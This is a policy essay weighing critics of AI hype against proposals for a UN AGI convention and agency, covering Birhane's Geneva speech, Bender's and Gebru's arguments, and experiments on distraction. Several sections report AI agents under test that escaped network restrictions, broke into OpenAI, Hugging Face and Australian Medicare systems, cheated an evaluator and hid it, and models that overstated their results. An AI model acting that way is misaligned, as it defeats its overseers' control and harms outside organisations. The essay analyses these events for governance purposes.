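Birhane objects to the UN's optimism about AI. The AI for Good summit presents AI as a way to reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on problems such as hunger, education and equality. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Birhane argued that these problems need political will and negotiation, which no technology can supply. She would drop the phrase "AI for good" and have governments demand sound evidence of benefits before adopting a system.

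According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), Birhane's main example in Geneva was Smart Check, which Amsterdam built to score people's eligibility for welfare. The city left out names, ages, nationalities and area codes, used only 15 criteria and invited outsiders to criticise the design. She said the city "did everything right" and still had to halt the system. She concludes that careful design can't solve a social problem. The case also gives some reason for hope, because Amsterdam opened its system to scrutiny and then stopped it.

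Birhane almost didn't give the speech. She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that about two hours beforehand the organisers asked her to change her slides or switch to an informal conversation on stage. She removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and cut a slide that linked Meta to illegal downloading of data. She refused to remove a slide against AI for war crimes, showing the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers wanted her to drop it or add hundreds of other logos so that it wouldn't incriminate those five companies. She thinks the organisers gave way because another speaker had suggested that she talk to *The New York Times*.

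On stage she called on the UN and its members to end their partnerships with companies that have contracts with governments "accelerating war". She also wanted cloud computing regulated as a dual-use technology, meaning one with civilian and military uses. She said the summit should judge itself by how much room it gives criticism, not by how many people or chief executives attend, and that letting her speak was "a good start".

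This account of the negotiation comes only from Birhane, though the transcript shows that she criticised Microsoft and Google by name. If she is right, a UN agency that depended on AI companies for money, expertise or access to their models could come under similar pressure. So could an agency for AI in general, so the episode is a reason to make any UN agency on AI independent of the industry.

Birhane's argument about politics bears more directly on AGI, because campaigners for a UN session say AGI could help end poverty and cure cancer. An advanced system might well find a drug people have missed, but governments would still have to decide who gets it. She told Goudarzi that "bigger scale general AI has to go", and that small models built for a purpose and managed with communities might do some good. This suggests she would see little point in a treaty to share AGI's benefits, though she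 might accept one that stopped companies from building it.

### Regulating people and companies

In *'Artificial Intelligence' Isn't a Tool*, a January 2026 interview with Gulan, Bender was asked which global model of governance would be realistic. She replied that "AI" isn't one thing, so regulating it makes no sense. Regulators should instead look at "the people and organizations that are actually acting in the world" and work out which existing rights need strengthening. She named privacy, environmental protection and workers' right to organise, and said the public also needs ways to tell authentic media from synthetic. A government that follows a chatbot's advice is as responsible for the decision as one that reads tea leaves. By this reasoning, Bender would oppose an AGI agency, and probably a general AI agency too.

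Bender's rule about tea leaves works well when an official asks for advice and acts on it, but it is harder to apply when an agent does something nobody ordered. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Bender's rule correctly places responsibility on OpenAI. But many computer-crime laws apply only if a person meant to break in, so lawmakers may need new rules for agents, even if they never define AI as a whole.

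Five days after AI executives briefed the Security Council, Ringer published an article in Truthout accusing company leaders of using fear to lobby for regulations that suit them. Ringer cites "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", a declaration by 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. The mathematicians used "misalignment", a word usually applied to AI systems, to complain about the companies. Ringer likewise responds to talk of machines disempowering humanity by arguing that companies are already choosing to disempower people.

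Like Gebru's charge of regulatory capture, this gives UN delegates a reason to be suspicious but doesn't help them decide which rules to reject. Alexander notes that the companies' warnings now include proposals to slow AI progress by agreement. Such an agreement might reduce the companies' sales, or it might protect the leading companies from new rivals. Delegates would have to read its terms to find out which.

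Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) combines distrust of AI companies with fear of what they are building. The digital rights group, which campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for past harm and prevents future harm. A government could share all of Ringer's suspicions and still want international rules on the most capable systems.

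### Which systems an AGI convention would cover

Three illustrative cases are a city's biased welfare-fraud system, a drone that chooses and attacks targets without human approval, and a frontier AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers.

| System | Would a convention limited to AGI apply? | Can the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue discuss it? |
|---|---|---|
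| Biased welfare-fraud system | No, because it does one narrow task | Yes |
| Autonomous weapon | No, unless AGI controls it | No, because their mandate excludes military AI |
| Frontier AI agent | It depends on the definition of AGI | Yes |

The convention would not cover the welfare system, the kind of AI that Birhane and AlgorithmWatch worry about most. The campaigners' first open letter proposed a separate part on narrow systems, which would have covered it. Campaigners could reply that no treaty covers everything, and that nobody objects to nuclear treaties for not addressing road deaths.

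The drone falls outside both the Panel and the Dialogue because, as the United Nations report explains, the General Assembly limited them to "the non-military domain". A single forum for AI in general therefore still does not cover all of AI's present harms. Birhane's proposal on cloud computing would reach some military uses through the companies that supply them.

Campaigners most want a treaty to cover the agent, but it is the case least certain to count as AGI. It might qualify if AGI means matching people on most cognitive tasks, but not if AGI must be able to rewrite its own code. A treaty that applied only to AGI would also give companies that now advertise their progress towards AGI a reason to deny having reached it. That is another reason to define a treaty's scope by what systems can do.

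### What the critics want instead

Gebru and Bender would start by enforcing existing law against companies and governments. AlgorithmWatch adds rights impact assessments. Before an authority uses a system, it would work out whose rights the system could harm, how badly, and how to reduce the danger. Müller and Spielkamp describe assessment tools that compare risks systematically, make clear the limits of the comparison and draw on a range of people's views. They also want research in particular places. When AlgorithmWatch studied language models during regional elections in Germany and a national election in Switzerland, it found that safeguards against misinformation didn't effectively recognise regional candidates, a problem that a test designed for the whole world could easily miss.

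The critics' other proposals concern the industry behind the models. Bender wants labour and environmental protections. Kak wants taxes that redistribute the wealth from AI, as well as public investment in forms of AI that are accountable to communities. Birhane wants companies to test AI at least as rigorously as toasters, which must meet safety standards before anyone can sell them.

People affected by AI should also have a say. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes how Gebru's institute includes communities from the moment researchers choose a problem, pays community members for their work, and accepts that the right decision may be not to build something. A UN session run this way would hear from welfare claimants and data workers as well as ministers and chief executives.

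Supporters of an AGI convention can reply that such tools act only after harm occurs and don't apply across borders. The United Nations report partly supports the first point, finding that many governance frameworks still respond to harm better than they prevent it. That point is fair for lawsuits, but impact assessments and product tests take place before a system is in use. Even these may come too late for frontier agents. Ringer notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing routine testing at the time. An assessment before release would have missed the attack, so regulators would also need rules for what happens inside the laboratory.

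The point about borders is harder for the critics to answer. Australia can pass laws on AI and sue a company that does business there, but it can't send inspectors into a laboratory in California without American consent. According to the United Nations report, most states depend on systems they can't inspect or audit. When one of them assesses a foreign model's effect on rights, it has to rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. The critics' own tools would therefore work better with an international agreement on access to models and test records. Governments could negotiate that without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

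### Can criticism make governance look futile?

Oldenburg and Papyshev think that critical scholarship can discourage regulation altogether. They compared a statement of principles from Gebru's institute with one from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI could cause human extinction, and with a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. They argue that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. Critical scholars can become fatalistic in their own way, believing that AI's harms are so deeply embedded in society that governing them is futile.

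The evidence for this charge is thin. One text can't represent a whole field, and Oldenburg and Papyshev also call critical scholarship "pro-regulation" and credit it with influencing the EU's AI Act. They describe Gebru's institute as expecting AI to entrench inequality unless people resist, which is a reason to act. But the charge does apply to some of the critics' language. Birhane told the Geneva summit that using existing AI on complex political problems was like "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace". Anyone who accepts that comparison would see little point in better standards for welfare algorithms. They could still support a ban, which is also a form of governance and needs someone to enforce it. So delegates should ask the critics which systems they would repair and which they would forbid.

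Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather judge rules by their observed results, monitor systems continuously and reclassify them as evidence comes in. This approach suits a welfare system, whose mistakes a city can count and correct, but not a catastrophe that people would observe only once.

### A separate body for AGI

The proposal for an AGI agency should be compared with the alternatives, which the campaigners' expert panel did not have to do. A separate agency could hire specialists in frontier models and concentrate on a few dangers. Governments might also agree to create it sooner, because they wouldn't first have to settle their differences over welfare algorithms or data workers' pay.

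However, the same companies, training methods and data centres can produce both a chatbot that discriminates and an agent that escapes its developers' control. An inspector already reading a laboratory's training records could look for both problems. Two agencies would duplicate that work and argue over which systems counted as AGI. The critics' focus on companies therefore favours a single body, at least for those who accept "AI" as a workable subject for one.

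Bengio's complaint about the Scientific Panel gives the campaigners good reason to fear that a general body would neglect loss of control. The body could guard against this by giving a frontier unit its own mandate, staff and budget. The unit could start work on today's agents without waiting for governments to agree that AGI had arrived.

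## Three disputed claims and the evidence on them

How much attention the UN should give to frontier AI depends partly on whether three of the critics' claims are true: that the danger is speculative, that talk of it serves the industry, and that such talk diverts attention from present harms. Events and research since 2024 are relevant to all three.

### Whether the danger is speculative

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced mathematical breakthroughs. Gebru and Bender responded in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, which MIT Technology Review published on 22 September. They argue that the hacks were really security failures, and that the mathematics was less novel than it looked. In their view, the companies describe software in human terms to make it look like an early form of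 AGI, and much of the press has repeated that language.

A day earlier, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had released *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the most serious incident. It reports that agents OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past network restrictions between May and July. They also communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel drew on both companies' disclosures and on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

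The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly agrees with Gebru and Bender. The press release for its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "immediate lesson". But the Panel is more worried about training. It found that today's methods can give agents aims that nobody chose, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide it. The brief doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It is therefore good evidence that agents can behave this way, but much weaker evidence about extinction.

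Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject even this much. They write that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". They argue that if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and leaves the rules weak, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. This is a good explanation, but it is very close to what safety researchers mean by misalignment. OpenAI presumably didn't want agents that cheat their evaluators, but got them anyway. Better network security might have contained the agents, but it wouldn't have changed what they had learned to do. If ordinary commercial pressures are the cause, other companies should expect similar trouble.

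Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case on anthropomorphism, or describing machines as if they were people. They quote the Panel's statement that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. The Panel inferred that motive from text the agents had written. Tucker and colleagues argue that such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context. They may be right about the motive, but messages between agents can help coordinate an attack whether or not the agents have intentions.

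In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed Australia's health statistics through a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". This was a present harm, though a small one. The delay also counts against Gebru and Bender's suspicion that companies publicise these incidents to show off their products. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, adds that OpenAI was "forced to acknowledge" an attack by its agents on a German wiki. The suspicion fits Anthropic better, which Gebru and Bender describe as proudly disclosing its own incidents.

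Gebru and Bender had some grounds in September for doubting claims about AI mathematics. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method behind its result on the equations of fluid flow after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). But later results make it hard to dismiss AI mathematics as marketing. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which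 a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The computer check shows that the proof isn't hype, though not how much of the credit belongs to Claude.

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In July the UN Panel had given a slower doubling time of four to seven months for the complexity of AI's tasks, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).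 If METR's trend continued, 27 hours would become about 270 in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. But these are mostly software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. A model that fails half the time on such tasks may be of little use where nobody can check its work.

Models also seem to be better at carrying out research tasks than at having the ideas behind them, a limit that matters for AGI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. Models did better in METR's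 November results, usually matching or beating the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. If models are weaker at having research ideas, the self-improving "mid AGI" in Glenn's slides needs an ability that Epoch AI did not find.

The critics were wrong to treat rapid progress as mostly marketing. In a single autumn, one AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while others failed to match a human training method. These results also support the critics' complaint about the word "AGI", because whether they amount to AGI still depends on the definition.

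How capable a system proves in tests doesn't determine who is responsible for it. OpenAI trained the agents and ran the tests, however capable the agents were. Tucker and colleagues think liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives governments enough grounds to act. Weil (2026) disagrees in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* and proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. A delegate could accept that the danger is real, reject "AGI" as a legal category and still hold the companies fully responsible.

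### Whether the framing serves industry

Green (2026) argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype is harmful whether or not the companies' claims are accurate, because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, spreads AI rapidly through other sectors and leaves the public without a say in where the technology is going. On this view, the Riemann proof does not answer the critics, because a true claim can help a company as much as a false one. But a government still needs to know whether a warning is true.

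Some of the evidence supports the critics. Company leaders urged the Security Council to back common standards and then signed voluntary ones at the White House, which gave them a reputation for responsibility without new legal duties. The expert report on AGI also relied partly on company leaders' forecasts, so diplomats who read it as independent advice were partly reading the industry's view of its own prospects.

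The UN's scientific panel has been criticised on similar grounds. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The reported ties are a good reason to check the Panel's work, but they don't show that the donors influenced its findings, and the Panel did criticise basic security in OpenAI's tests. Green would probably reply that a brief can embarrass a company and still make its products look powerful.

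The evidence on the other side is stronger when it comes to the UN proposals. The Millennium Project and the Council of Presidents, not AI companies, started the campaign. The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, rejects global governance of AI altogether, so a company hoping to capture an international AGI agency would first have to persuade Washington to accept one. The framing may well help companies in American politics, where voluntary standards have followed their warnings, but there is little sign so far that it has helped them at the UN.

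Many people who fear extinction also attack the companies. Futrelle's article appeared in *The Nation*, an American magazine, eight days before Gebru and Bender's, and its advice was to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Futrelle quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Gebru and Bender list the attention Coxon received among the summer's examples of hype. But Coxon gave up a job to accuse two employers by name, and so is unlikely to have been promoting either. Futrelle reports that the accusation set off new demands in Washington.

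The critics have a stronger reply in the case of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Futrelle quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, and such a warning can make the company look powerful and honest. The warning may also be sincere, so the measures a speaker supports are a better guide than the fears they express. Binding limits would put the companies at some disadvantage, while voluntary standards mostly leave them in charge.

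### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

The best direct test of the distraction claim comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how large their impact would be.

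The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

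| Study and participants | Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 3,000 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Study 2: 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Study 2 | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Study 3: 4,800 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Study 3 | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
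| Study 3 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Study 3 | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction talk distracted people from immediate harms, most of these effects should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. This result, the most favourable to the critics, suggests that people who read about extinction thought immediate harms mattered less, but the larger third study repeated the question and found no such drop. Participants in that study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

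The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. The ratings also let participants worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. But a legislature has a limited number of sitting days, and a small country's UN mission may have one diplomat for all technology policy, so any time they spend on AGI has to come from something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open the questions about institutions, funding and regulation.

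For *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted their findings into 14 categories, covering effects on individuals, society and the natural world. They argue that two international initiatives of 2023, the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, instead gave priority to speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety. They call the result a "visibility gap" between real consequences and speculative risks.

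The review is good evidence that researchers had documented many harms by 2023. It is weaker evidence that talk of extinction pushed those harms off the agenda, because it covered academic papers and did not measure how governments spent their time or money. The summit might have been narrow for other reasons. For example, governments may find it easier to agree about a future catastrophe than about discrimination by their own welfare offices.

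*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 philosophical analysis, raises a similar problem about causes in the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people by increasing hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry. The analysis accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms. However, this is an objection to lobbying, which executives can do without mentioning extinction.

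Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that campaigns centred on existential risk haven't produced sustained mobilisation. A message that fails to move the public is unlikely to crowd out much else in public debate, but it could still change a summit's agenda by persuading a few ministers.

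At the UN, the record is mixed. The scientific panel's July 2026 report covers seven domains, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists. Four of them are mainly about AI's effects on people and societies:

- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- individual and cultural flourishing, including child safety.

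The other three are AI science and its likely course; security, systems and the environment; and management, governance and reliability. These allow more discussion of loss of control, but they also cover present harms such as environmental damage. The headings don't show how much weight each subject received, but they do indicate that the report hasn't dropped present harms. Bengio's complaint that the Panel's members worried more about current harms also supports this.

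Press coverage could still give a different impression. The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story on the report under a headline about catastrophic risks. Bengio had encouraged that emphasis by saying in the Panel's press release that science couldn't guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm. A reader who saw only the headline would not have known that the report also covered schools and farming.

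The Panel's next choice, to devote its first thematic brief to loss of control, gives the critics better evidence. It released the brief as world leaders gathered in New York. Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel chose this incident out of all those it could have studied. The most obvious reasons are that the incident was recent and serious, and that the Panel had unusually detailed evidence about it. Still, biased welfare systems rarely produce a single dramatic event, so a panel that picks its subjects from the news will tend to neglect them, though we will need to see the next few briefs to know whether this Panel does.

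Gebru says that talk of superintelligence obscures autonomous weapons, so they are a useful test of that claim. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for such weapons. They gave experts two years to draw up a text and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The Security Council had met on frontier AI two months earlier, and that attention did not prevent progress on autonomous weapons.

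Talk of AGI might have slowed progress on regulating autonomous weapons, but there are more direct explanations for the delay. Governments had discussed these weapons for 13 years, starting years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Neither country's interest in the weapons came from talk of AGI. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) reports that the Pentagon is setting up the command and wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. That is more than a year before the experts in Geneva are due to finish.
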